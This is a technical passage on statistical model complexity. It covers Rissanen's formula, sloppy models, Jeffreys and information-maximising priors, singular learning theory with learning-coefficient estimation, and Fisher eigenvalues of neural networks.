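Rissanen's formula was inaccurate for Navarro's forgetting models because one direction of the larger family was too thin for the data to resolve. Many models in physics and biology have dozens of such directions, and each one adds to the error.

A Gaussian example shows how large the error is. Suppose a measurement has noise with standard deviation 1, and the family allows its mean to lie anywhere in an interval of length L. For data inside the interval, the maximised density is 1/√(2π), which contributes L/√(2π) to C. For data outside it, the best member is the nearest endpoint, and these data contribute two half Gaussians that add up to 1. The exact value is therefore

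C = 1 + L/√(2π),

and Rissanen's formula keeps only the second term. For a long interval the missing 1 hardly matters. For L = 0.01, the exact log C is 0.004 nats and the formula gives −5.5.

When the means of several measurements range over separate intervals, C is the product of these factors and the errors add up. In the table, the first interval is 100 noise widths long and each later interval is a tenth as long as the one before.

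| Directions | Thinnest width | Exact log C | Rissanen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.32 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.69 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.70 | −4.59 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 5.70 | −12.42 |

The exact penalty stops growing once the new directions are thinner than the noise. The formula's penalty instead falls and becomes negative, which is impossible for the exact penalty because C is at least 1 for any family.

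Thin directions also do little harm to prediction. A direction of width w can move the fitted predictions by at most w noise widths, so it adds at most ½w² nats to the excess test loss on a repeat of the experiment, or 0.005 nats for w = 0.1. A long direction adds half a nat on average. AIC adds a penalty of 1 nat for each direction, thin or long.

Repeating the experiment n times multiplies every width by √n, so the formula eventually becomes accurate. For the last row of the table, this takes well over a million repetitions. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, note that scientific models commonly have parameter directions 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the main one, which would require 10²⁰ repetitions.

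### Sloppy models and hyper-ribbons

Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, call a model sloppy if the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix and the widths of its manifold both span several powers of ten, with roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale. They call such a manifold a hyper-ribbon, because it is much longer than it is wide, much wider than it is thick, and so on. Changing the units of the parameters changes the eigenvalues but not the widths, because the researchers measure the widths along geodesics from the best fit to the edges of the manifold. Their examples include models of cell signalling, particle accelerators and power grids.

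The standard example is a sum of decaying exponentials, such as the radiation from a mixture of isotopes. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, use two isotopes in equal amounts, with predicted signal

y(t) = ½ (exp(−k₁t) + exp(−k₂t)),

and measure it at two times, the later one e ≈ 2.72 times the earlier. With Gaussian noise of fixed size σ, the Fisher distance between two settings of the decay rates is the ordinary distance between their predictions divided by σ. The possible predictions fill a thin curved strip in the plane, from (0, 0), where both isotopes decay at once, to (1, 1), where neither decays. The lower edge of the strip is the simpler model with k₁ = k₂.

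The strip is 1.41 long, measured along the diagonal, and 0.082 wide on average. If σ = 1/7, these are 9.9 and 0.57 noise widths, so the data constrain a prediction's position along the strip but hardly across it. Rissanen's formula gives a penalty of −0.10 nats for the full model and 1.45 nats for the k₁ = k₂ edge. It correctly gives the full model the larger penalty only when σ is below 0.030, which takes more than 20 times as much data.

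Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2019), in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of model predictions*, explain why hyper-ribbons are so common. Their model predicts a function y(t) at N times, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They assume that, for all parameter values, the function extends smoothly from this interval to an ellipse in the complex plane, where its magnitude stays below a fixed bound M. A number ρ > 1 measures the size of the ellipse, and smoother functions allow a larger ρ.

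They then write y(t) as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval. By a classical theorem, the coefficient of the j-th polynomial is at most 2Mρ⁻ʲ, so the early coefficients can vary widely and the later ones hardly at all. The N predictions are a fixed matrix times the first N coefficients, plus a small error from cutting off the series. They must therefore lie inside an ellipsoid whose j-th width is of order

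ρ⁻ʲ + ρ⁻ᴺ,

where the second term covers the cut-off error.

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The researchers applied it to a sum of eleven exponentials, a formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction, and an epidemic model, each evaluated at 11 time points. All three manifolds fit inside the same ellipsoid, with ρ about 3.81, so the limit on each width is about a quarter of the limit on the one before. The computed widths shrink at a similar rate. A twelfth exponential would therefore add a parameter without making the manifold noticeably thicker.

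The proof covers models with smooth predictions and Gaussian noise. A sloppy model may have no useful low-dimensional description if the data are precise enough. Quinn and colleagues give the standard model of cosmology as an example, since measurements of the microwave background determine all its parameters.

### Where the Jeffreys prior puts its weight

The Jeffreys prior spreads probability evenly over Fisher volume, and on a thin manifold that volume depends mostly on widths the experiment cannot detect. Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a cone that has one long direction of Fisher length L and d − 1 thin directions. The thin widths all grow in proportion to s, the position along the cone, which runs from 0 at the tip to 1 at the other end. Each width multiplies the volume, so the prior density along the long direction is proportional to sᵈ⁻¹.

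With d = 26 and L = 50, half the prior probability lies in the last 1.3 units of the cone. If a measurement gives s = 10 with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is 12.1, about two standard errors too high, only because the cone is thicker at larger s. The paper's approximation for the shift, (d − 1)/s, gives 2.5.

The effect is much stronger in their decay model, which has up to 26 rates. They simulated measurements at 26 times with noise of 0.1. The Jeffreys prior gives a reasonable fit with three rates, but with 26 it moves the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit. The data then provide less than one bit of information about the parameters.

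They also compute a score called bias pressure. For each member θ of the family, they take the expected extra code length, or KL divergence, from encoding data from θ with the prior-weighted average of all members, then subtract the mean of this quantity over the prior. The largest bias pressure for the 26-rate model is above 500 bits, so for some members the Jeffreys code uses nearly 20 extra bits on each of the 26 measurements, even though it is close to optimal in large samples.

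Abbott and Machta distinguish this problem from overfitting. The extra parameters barely affect the predictions, so they cannot fit much noise. The poor predictions come from the prior.

### Priors that maximise information

Mattingly and colleagues choose the prior that maximises the mutual information between the parameters and the data, the amount by which the data are expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Statisticians had used this criterion before, but usually in the limit of unlimited data, where it gives the Jeffreys prior. Mattingly and colleagues keep the sample size finite. The resulting prior also minimises the largest expected extra code length over all members of the family.

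For one coin toss, the optimal prior puts probability ½ on a coin that always lands heads and ½ on one that always lands tails. For two tosses, it puts 15/34 on each of these coins and 2/17 on the fair coin. The largest expected extra code length under this two-toss prior is 0.75 nats, compared with 0.98 under the Jeffreys prior. As the number of tosses grows, the optimal prior puts weight on more coins between the two extremes, and in the limit it approaches the Jeffreys prior.

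The optimal prior almost always puts all its weight on isolated points. It can put weight only on the members with the largest KL divergence to the average distribution. With finite data, this divergence is a smooth (analytic) function of the parameters, so it generally reaches its maximum only at isolated points.

In the two-isotope model, these points lie only at the two ends of the strip when the noise is large. As the noise falls, new points appear along the edge where k₁ = k₂, then along the other edges, and finally inside the strip. Each edge is a simpler model with one parameter fixed or tied to another, so the prior selects a simpler model when the data cannot support the full one. At σ = 1/7 the prior almost ignores the width of the strip. By about σ = 1/50, which takes about 50 times as much data, both decay rates matter.

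Abbott and Machta found that in the decay model this prior yields essentially the same information for any number of rates above three. In a model of an enzyme reaction with eight rate constants, the prior spreads its weight over at least five edges. None of these describes the reaction well alone, so choosing one simplified model would give a worse description.

One drawback of the prior is that it depends on how much data the experimenter plans to collect. Another is that its separate points will almost certainly miss the true parameters. Mattingly and colleagues accept this because an effective theory is meant to leave out details that the experiment cannot detect. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defends MDL in a similar way: choosing simple models for small samples can be a sensible strategy even when the truth is complex.

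The prior is also hard to compute. Quinn and colleagues propose an approximation that draws data sets from the NML distribution and adds weight to the member that best fits each one. The manifold's edges best fit data that fall outside it, so they receive extra weight. For the Gaussian mean on an interval, the two endpoints together receive 1/(1 + L/√(2π)) of the weight, which is 71% for L = 1 and 2% for L = 100.

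All these comparisons use simulated experiments with known noise. They measure information and bias, not whether the optimal prior lowers the test loss on real data.

### Infinite volumes

A direction can also be too long, as with an unrestricted Gaussian mean, where C is infinite and the Jeffreys prior cannot be normalised. Mattingly and colleagues note that the evidence for a family under such a prior is infinite, though the posterior may still be well defined.

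Restricting the range fixes this, but the penalty then depends on the limit. The penalty is 2.2 nats if the mean must lie within 10 noise widths of zero, and 6.7 nats if it must lie within 1,000.

Another repair replaces the hard limit with a weight w(θ) that falls off gradually, which the MDL literature calls a luckiness function. The code maximises p(x; θ) w(θ) instead of p(x; θ) and then normalises as before. With w(θ) = exp(−θ²/(2s²)) and a single measurement x with unit noise, the regret relative to the best-fitting mean is

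½ log(1 + s²) + x²/(2(1 + s²)).

For s = 10 this is 2.3 nats at x = 0 and 6.8 nats at x = 30, so the regret depends on the data. The code is short if the data happen to lie where w is large, hence the name. In this example the code is identical to a Bayesian average under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s. The statistician must still choose s, but data far from zero now have a larger regret instead of being ruled out.

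In linear regression, putting a Gaussian weight of this kind on every coefficient leads to ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the coefficient vector.

### Log volume and double descent

Test error often falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak when the model has just enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Criteria such as AIC, whose penalty grows steadily with the parameter count, do not predict the second fall. Cheema and Sugiyama (2020), in *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects*, suggest that the volume term might offset that growth.

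They study linear regression with N cases, D features and independent standard Gaussian inputs X. The noise has standard deviation σ, and the squared length of the coefficient vector may not exceed P, which keeps the volume finite. The log volume then has two parts:

log V = ½ log det(XᵀX) + log( B_D(√P) / σᴰ ),

where B_D(r) is the volume of a ball of radius r in D dimensions. The first part depends on the inputs and the second on the allowed coefficients. The volume of a ball of radius 1 is 5.3 in five dimensions and 0.026 in twenty, and it continues to shrink towards zero. Cheema and Sugiyama argue that this shrinkage can counteract the growing penalty for D.

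When D exceeds N, the determinant of XᵀX is zero, so the paper adds a multiple of the identity matrix to XᵀX and averages over random inputs. The first part then contains the channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory that is at most (N/2) log(1 + P/σ²) for any number of features.

But the complexity of these families cannot fall as D grows. A regression with D features contains the one with D − 1, since the last coefficient can be zero, and adding distributions to a family never reduces C. A falling log volume here is the thin-manifold error again. The authors' own bound on the full penalty does not fall either. Stirling's approximation for the ball volume reduces it to

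(D/2) log N + (N/2) log(1 + P/σ²) − ½ log(πD),

which rises by about 2.9 nats with each new feature when N = 300.

The first term of this expression counts the sample size twice, because XᵀX already sums the information from all N cases. Without that term the penalty is nearly flat in D, which still suggests that complexity saturates. However, the limit is ½ log(1 + P/σ²) nats per label. A forecaster that ignores the inputs and predicts every label from a Gaussian with variance P + σ² has exactly this excess loss, so a model could satisfy the limit without having learned anything.

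Another experiment used ridge regression on simulated data with 150 relevant features, with N = 300, 600 or 900 cases and up to D = 2,500 features. With a ridge penalty of 0.01, the test error and the length of the fitted coefficient vector both peaked at D = N. A penalty of 100 removed the peak. At large D, the test error levelled off under every penalty.

The peak therefore depends on the size of the fitted coefficients, which the volume calculation limits in advance. The calculation is consistent with the levelling off, but it explains neither the peak nor the second fall. Cheema and Sugiyama themselves warn against using the MDL code length directly in bounds on test error.

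### The training paths of deep networks

Deep networks might have thin manifolds too, despite their many parameters. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) examined the predictions networks make during training. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size (0.3 to 44 million parameters), optimisation method, regularisation, data augmentation and initial weights. They recorded each run at about 70 moments, which gave 151,407 models.

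They represented each model by its predicted probabilities on all 50,000 training images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They measured the distance between two models by averaging −log Σ √(p_c q_c) over the images, where p_c and q_c are the models' probabilities for class c. The same sum appears in the Fisher-Rao distance between two dice. They then used a variant of principal component analysis to find the low-dimensional map that best preserves the distances between all pairs of models.

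| Predictions on | Preserved by 3 dimensions | Preserved by 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet | 84% | 96% |

The percentages are "explained stress", which is similar to explained variance. The ImageNet row covers 792 models trained on a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Training starts near a point the researchers call ignorance, where every class has equal probability, and moves towards the point where every image has its correct label. Architecture affected the route most, followed by the optimisation method. A large residual network followed nearly the same route as a small one but went further in the same number of updates. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common route when the researchers trained them on the correct labels.

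In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers argue that the bound from smooth predictions cannot explain this result. Deep networks can fit any labels, including random ones, so the set of all their possible predictions is not thin, although the part that training visits is. Linear models trained on the same images follow routes similar to those of the deep networks, and a map built from the linear models alone preserved the distances among all the models nearly as well as a map built from all of them. The researchers therefore analysed linear regression, where they could derive the geometry.

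Under gradient descent, the error of a linear model splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the input correlation matrix. Each step multiplies a component by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is the component's eigenvalue. The analysis assumes that the eigenvalues decrease as exp(−(i − 1)c), which roughly matches real images, text and sound. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.5, fifty steps remove practically all of the second component, but 84% of the eleventh and 99.9% of the twenty-first remain, so the predictions have moved in only a few directions.

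Three quantities control the dimension of the set of training paths:

- the rate c at which the input eigenvalues decrease;
- the size of the true weights relative to the initial ones;
- the number of gradient steps.

The targets determine the few widest directions, and random differences between initial weights determine the many narrow ones. Large initial weights spread the paths out, and long training can make this spread visible in more directions. When the true weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance in a broad range of settings.

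### Low-dimensional paths and test error

Networks on the same low-dimensional manifold can have very different test errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mao and colleagues, the large residual networks had a median test error of 9.6% and a median training error of 0.0%, while the fully connected networks had 39.7% and 1.5%. The networks' test-set predictions varied in few ways, but similar predictions can share the same errors, and networks with the same architecture tended to misclassify the same images.

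The measure of dimension also gives most weight to large distances, such as the one from ignorance to the end of training. It gives little weight to the smaller differences between fully trained networks, although these may determine which network predicts best.

An extreme case is linear regression on 100 cases with 10,000 independent features of equal variance and noiseless labels, trained by gradient descent from zero weights. All eigenvalues of the 100-by-100 correlation matrix are nearly equal, so every component of the error shrinks at nearly the same rate. The predictions therefore move from zero to the labels along an almost straight, practically one-dimensional path, and the final training error is zero. But the 100 cases determine only about 1% of the true weight vector's squared length, so the squared test error is about 99% of that of a model that always predicts zero. The path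 would be just as straight with random labels.

A complexity penalty cannot just count the dimensions of the path, either. The path on the training images ends near the correct labels, so specifying it before training would require already knowing them. A code that uses the path must therefore also include a description of where it leads.

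## Models whose Fisher matrix is singular

Some parameter changes in a thin manifold alter the predictions too little to detect from the data, but in a singular model some changes don't alter the predictions at all. Rissanen's formula therefore fails for singular models at every sample size. According to Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, singular models include neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians, matrix factorisations and almost every other model that extracts hidden structure from data.

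### Redundant weights

A network with two hidden units shows how the redundancy arises. Its prediction is

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

and the observations equal f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Swapping the two units, each with both of its weights, leaves f unchanged. So does reversing the signs of both weights of one unit. Each distribution therefore appears at eight places in the parameter space, and the Fisher volume counts it eight times, which makes log V too large by ln 8 = 2.08 nats. With 100 hidden units the excess is 433 nats. A statistician could correct for these copies by dividing the volume by their number.

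Two other kinds of redundancy can't be corrected so simply. In both, all the weights along a line give the same distribution. If a₁ = 0, the first unit is switched off and b₁ has no effect. The derivative of f with respect to b₁ is then zero for every input, so the Fisher matrix has a row of zeros. If b₁ = b₂, the units merge and only the sum a₁ + a₂ affects the predictions. The derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are then equal, so the matrix has two equal rows.

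On these lines, a smaller network could compute the same function. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey of the algebraic geometry of networks, describes this link between singularities and subnetworks as common. This matters for model selection because the classical formula breaks down at the best weights of a network with more units than it needs.

### Plateaus in training

In work published in 2006 and 2018, Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues studied how singularities affect gradient descent. Emin Orhan and Xaq Pitkow, in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), describe two kinds of plateau that this research found in shallow networks. In the first, the parameters move at random along a stable stretch of the line where two units have merged, until they reach a part from which they can escape. In the second, which they consider more relevant in practice, training passes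 near such a line and slows down.

The slowing occurs in the model y = abx + noise, a linear network with one hidden unit and two weights. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the inputs have mean square 1 and the true slope is c. The excess loss is ½(ab − c)², and its derivatives with respect to a and b are b(ab − c) and a(ab − c), which are small when a and b are small. With c = 1, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, takes 4.6 units of time to reach a slope of 0.5 from a = b = 0.01, and 9.2 units from a = b = 0.0001. The model y = wx + noise contains the same distributions, but gradient flow on w takes 0.7 units from either starting slope.

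The natural gradient, which measures steps with the Fisher metric, removes the difference. The Fisher matrix has no inverse here, but with a generalised inverse the natural gradient also takes the slope ab to 0.5 in 0.7 units. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that Amari and colleagues likewise found that the natural gradient avoids these slowdowns. They also concluded that in large networks the interaction between units cancels the regions that trap training.

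*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that exact singularities trap large networks. Gradient flow conserves certain combinations of the weights. In the abx model, for example, a² − b² never changes, so a path that starts with a² different from b² cannot pass through the singular point a = b = 0. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that after a commonly used random initialisation, the set of weights with the same conserved values has no singularities, with probability 1. Where singularities exist, gradient flow cannot reach them in finite time. The second kind of plateau is still possible, since a path can be slow without reaching a singularity.

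### Watanabe's formula

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the Gaussian approximation with a count of nearly optimal weights. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the truth to the model with weights w, less its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of weights with K(w) ≤ ε. In a regular model with d parameters, these weights fill an ellipsoid and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe proved that in general

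V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a whole number. With n observations, the weights that fit about as well as the best are roughly those with K(w) ≤ 1/n. The evidence for the model is therefore its best likelihood times a factor proportional to V(1/n), and the negative log evidence is

n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

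where Lₙ(w₀) is the training loss of an optimal set of weights w₀. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the dimension penalty of BIC. A singular model has λ of at most d/2, provided that the prior is positive at the optimal weights.

The proof relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. Near any optimal point, some change of variables turns K into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), apart from a harmless positive factor. The same change multiplies the volume element by a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). One variable alone would give a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/2k). The variable with the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks, so

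λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),

with the minimum also taken over the optimal points, and m is the number of variables that tie for it. In a regular model with K = a² + b², the substitution a = u, b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and a volume element |u| du dv. Then h = 1 and k = 1 for u, and λ = 1, which is d/2.

Finding the right change of variables is hard for most models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks and some three-layer ones, and derives upper bounds for others. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) finds that for networks with polynomial activation functions, λ at certain singular points is still half the number of weights left after subtracting the dimension of the network's symmetries, so these singularities do not lower λ any further.

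The same coefficient λ also determines the expected excess test loss of the Bayesian average over the posterior, which is about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model. The complexity penalty is λ log n in the evidence but only λ in the total test loss, so the conflict between BIC and AIC carries over to singular models (*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, 2022).

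### Two weights for one slope

Suppose the true slope of the abx model is zero. Then K = ½a²b², which is already a product of powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights. Both exponents (h + 1)/(2k) are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = d/2 = 1.

The volume can also be computed directly. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The nearly optimal weights fill a cross along the two axes, with area

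V(ε) = 4s (1 + ln(1/s)), where s = √(2ε).

For ε = 0.005 the cross covers 33% of the square. In the regular model y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with two independent inputs, the weights within the same tolerance form a disc that covers 0.8% of the square.

The table compares these models with the one-weight model y = wx + noise. The penalties are for the case where each weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1 and the sample's best-fitting slopes are exactly zero. The last column gives the expected excess test loss of the Bayesian average.

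| Model | Penalty, n = 100 | Penalty, n = 10,000 | Excess test loss, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.003 |
| y = wx | 2.08 | 4.38 | 0.005 |
| y = ax₁ + bx₂ | 4.15 | 8.76 | 0.010 |

BIC would give the abx model a penalty of 4.61 nats at n = 100. Both the abx model and the one-weight model have λ = ½, but the log log term makes the abx model's excess test loss lower, by about 40% at n = 100 and 20% at n = 10,000.

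Yet the first two rows describe the same set of distributions, so they have the same NML penalty and the same Fisher length, and only their priors differ. A uniform prior on a and b gives the slope w = ab the density −½ ln |w|, which is largest near zero. The singularity helps here because the true slope is also near zero. If the true slope were 0.5, the abx model's Bayesian penalty would be 0.37 nats larger than the one-weight model's.

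The benefit also depends on averaging over the posterior. Maximum likelihood fits the same slope in both models, with an expected excess of 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats at n = 100. It does worse in y = a tanh(bx) + noise when the true function is zero, because it fits the b in the allowed range for which tanh(bx) correlates best with the noise. The Bayesian average still has λ = ½ and m = 2 there. The Jeffreys prior also removes the advantage, because it is zero at singularities and gives λ of at least d/2, as Watanabe points out.

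### Estimating the coefficient near a trained solution

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the volume law to a small ball around one minimum w* of the loss. The resulting local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a particular trained network. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance ε is halved. A smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves it unchanged.

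Their estimator does not need Hironaka's change of variables. It draws weights w with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² ), with β = 1/log n,

and computes

λ̂ = nβ ( average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ).

The second term in the exponent keeps the samples near w*. The choice of β comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012), which proves that the average loss at this β has the same leading terms as the negative log evidence. For a quadratic loss without the second term, each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to λ̂, whatever the size of the curvature, and a flat direction adds nothing. The total is therefore d/2 when no direction is flat.

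Large networks need a sampler that takes little compute, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a batch of data, pulls the weights slightly towards w* and adds random noise. The chain becomes unstable if the step is too large and does not reach equilibrium if it is too small.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices and have no activation functions, allow a test against exact answers. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. For networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers of width ten, it gives these values:

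| Weight matrices | Weights | λ, true map of full rank | λ, true map zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 50 | 33.5 |

Lau and colleagues found that their estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely in networks with up to 100 million weights, after they tuned the sampler for each range of sizes. But Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all optimal weights, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the point they sampled.

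Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing optimal weights whose local coefficient they could compute exactly. They compared five samplers. Plain SGLD could reach an average error near zero, but many of its chains diverged at the step sizes that achieved this. It was accurate at typical points but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. RMSProp-SGLD, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated λ at typical points. No existing theorem explains why any of these samplers works. The standard guarantees require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, whereas the loss of a linear network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N.

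Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate at finite nβ may be far from λ. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the exact average for K = u²v², which is the abx loss up to a constant. At nβ = 10,000 the estimator's target is 0.43 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/log(nβ), so halving it would take an nβ more than a million times larger.

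### Measurements on trained networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss was close to zero in every run. This is the most direct evidence that the estimate tracks generalisation, but it is only a correlation, and the training settings might affect the LLC estimate and test accuracy separately. The true LLCs are unknown, so only comparisons between the runs are meaningful.

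For language models, the main evidence concerns compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, first extended the minimum description length principle to singular models. Like Barron and Cover's two-part code, theirs sends a member of a grid and then the data. A grid member's code length is the negative log of the share of weight space that gives almost the same distribution. With a grid spacing of order 1/n in KL divergence, the total length exceeds that of the ideal code by

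λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Balasubramanian gave every distinguishable distribution equal prior probability, whereas this code is shorter for distributions that many settings of the weights produce. The theorem assumes that the family contains the true distribution and that the observations are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language.

They then tested the connection on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, which have saved checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and recorded the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this number grew linearly with the LLC estimate (R² of at least 0.98).

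The fit is less informative than it looks because both quantities rise during training, and any measure that grew steadily with training would correlate with the number of values needed. The paper's theory also predicts about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight for a tolerance ε. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, which for the largest model would mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The paper calls such estimates unrealistic for large networks.

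The sampler settings may account for part of this. At β = 1/log n the chains were unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 with a tether of γ = 300. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h then adds not ½ but

½ h / (h + γ/(nβ)),

and γ/(nβ) is 10. Directions with curvature well below 10 hardly count. In the largest linear networks of Lau and colleagues, the same ratio was about 0.00001. The Pythia estimates are therefore closer to a count of steep directions than to the volume exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

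Researchers also use the LLC to follow how a network develops. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that LLC estimates for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, change at points in training where the models acquire recognisable new structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this evidence as largely retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events once training was over, but have not yet predicted a transition before it happened.

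Measurements during training have another problem, because an intermediate checkpoint is usually not a minimum of the loss. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST handwritten digits and computed several versions of the estimate from the same sampled weights. Some versions use the rise in loss from a reference value, and others use the variance of the loss, which needs no reference.

| Version of the estimate | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
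|---|---|---|
| Rise above the checkpoint's loss | 253 | 373 |
| Rise above the lowest loss sampled | 117 | 91 |
| Variance of the loss | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 180 | 228 |

Between these epochs the test loss fell from 0.094 to 0.075. Two versions suggest that the networks became more complex over this period, and two suggest that they became simpler. At epoch 1 the first version gives −3,161, but a learning coefficient cannot be negative.

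### Simplicity and gradient descent

A low learning coefficient means that a solution is easy for a particular model to express, not that the solution is simple in any wider sense. Joar Skalse raised this objection in 2023, and Lau and colleagues accept it. They give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = ½ and the lookup table λ = 1/16, so Bayesian learning is biased towards the lookup table. They suspect that real networks behave better, because their weights act more like the code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made answers, but they have no proof.

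The theory's account of training also concerns Bayesian learning. The posterior favours solutions with a lower value of n L + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ is the coefficient. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.001 nats. The posterior favours the first until n reaches about 527,000, then switches to the second. Researchers have seen similar transitions in networks trained by gradient descent, with the loss falling as the LLC rises. But the derivation covers a posterior that changes as data accumulate, whereas a network usually takes many gradient steps on a fixed data set. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by proponents of the theory, concedes that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior.

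The abx model with a true slope of zero shows how the posterior and gradient flow can differ. At n = 10,000, for a sample with a best-fitting slope of zero, about 14% of the posterior lies in the central 1% of the square, around the singular point a = b = 0. Gradient flow from a = 1 and b = 0.5 conserves a² − b² = 0.75, so it converges to a = 0.87 and b = 0. The predictions there are optimal, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move along the axis towards the singular point.

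The noise in stochastic gradient descent could pull training towards singular solutions. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect stochastic gradient methods to favour such solutions, but there is growing experimental evidence that they do. The paper's analysis assumes a small learning rate and smooth (analytic) activation functions, which excludes rectified linear units.

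## Fisher eigenvalues and effective dimension in neural networks

Estimates of the learning coefficient are unreliable for large networks, so researchers often describe a network by the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix at one setting of the weights. Each eigenvalue is the squared Fisher length of a unit step in weight space along the corresponding eigenvector. There are as many eigenvalues as weights, but if most of them are close to zero, steps along most eigenvectors hardly affect the predictions. Several authors have therefore replaced the number of weights, as a measure of dimension, with a count based on the eigenvalues.

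### The spectrum of a wide random network

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, used mean-field theory to calculate the Fisher eigenvalues of fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights and very wide layers. The input to a unit in a wide layer is a sum of many random terms, so it is approximately Gaussian, and a few averages per layer describe both the signals that pass forward and the gradients that pass back. The calculation assumes that the signals and gradients use separate sets of random weights. They actually share the same weights, but results based on this assumption had agreed well with earlier experiments.

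The outputs are the means of Gaussians with variance 1, so the Fisher matrix is the average of JᵀJ over the T training inputs, where J is the Jacobian. For layers of M units and C outputs, the eigenvalues satisfy

mean = C κ₁ / M, largest = α ( κ₂ (T − 1)/T + κ₁/T ) M.

Here αM² is approximately the number of weights, κ₁ reflects the length of the gradient for one input, and κ₂ reflects the overlap between the gradients for two different inputs. Because α, κ₁ and κ₂ do not depend on the width M, doubling the width halves the mean eigenvalue and doubles the largest one.

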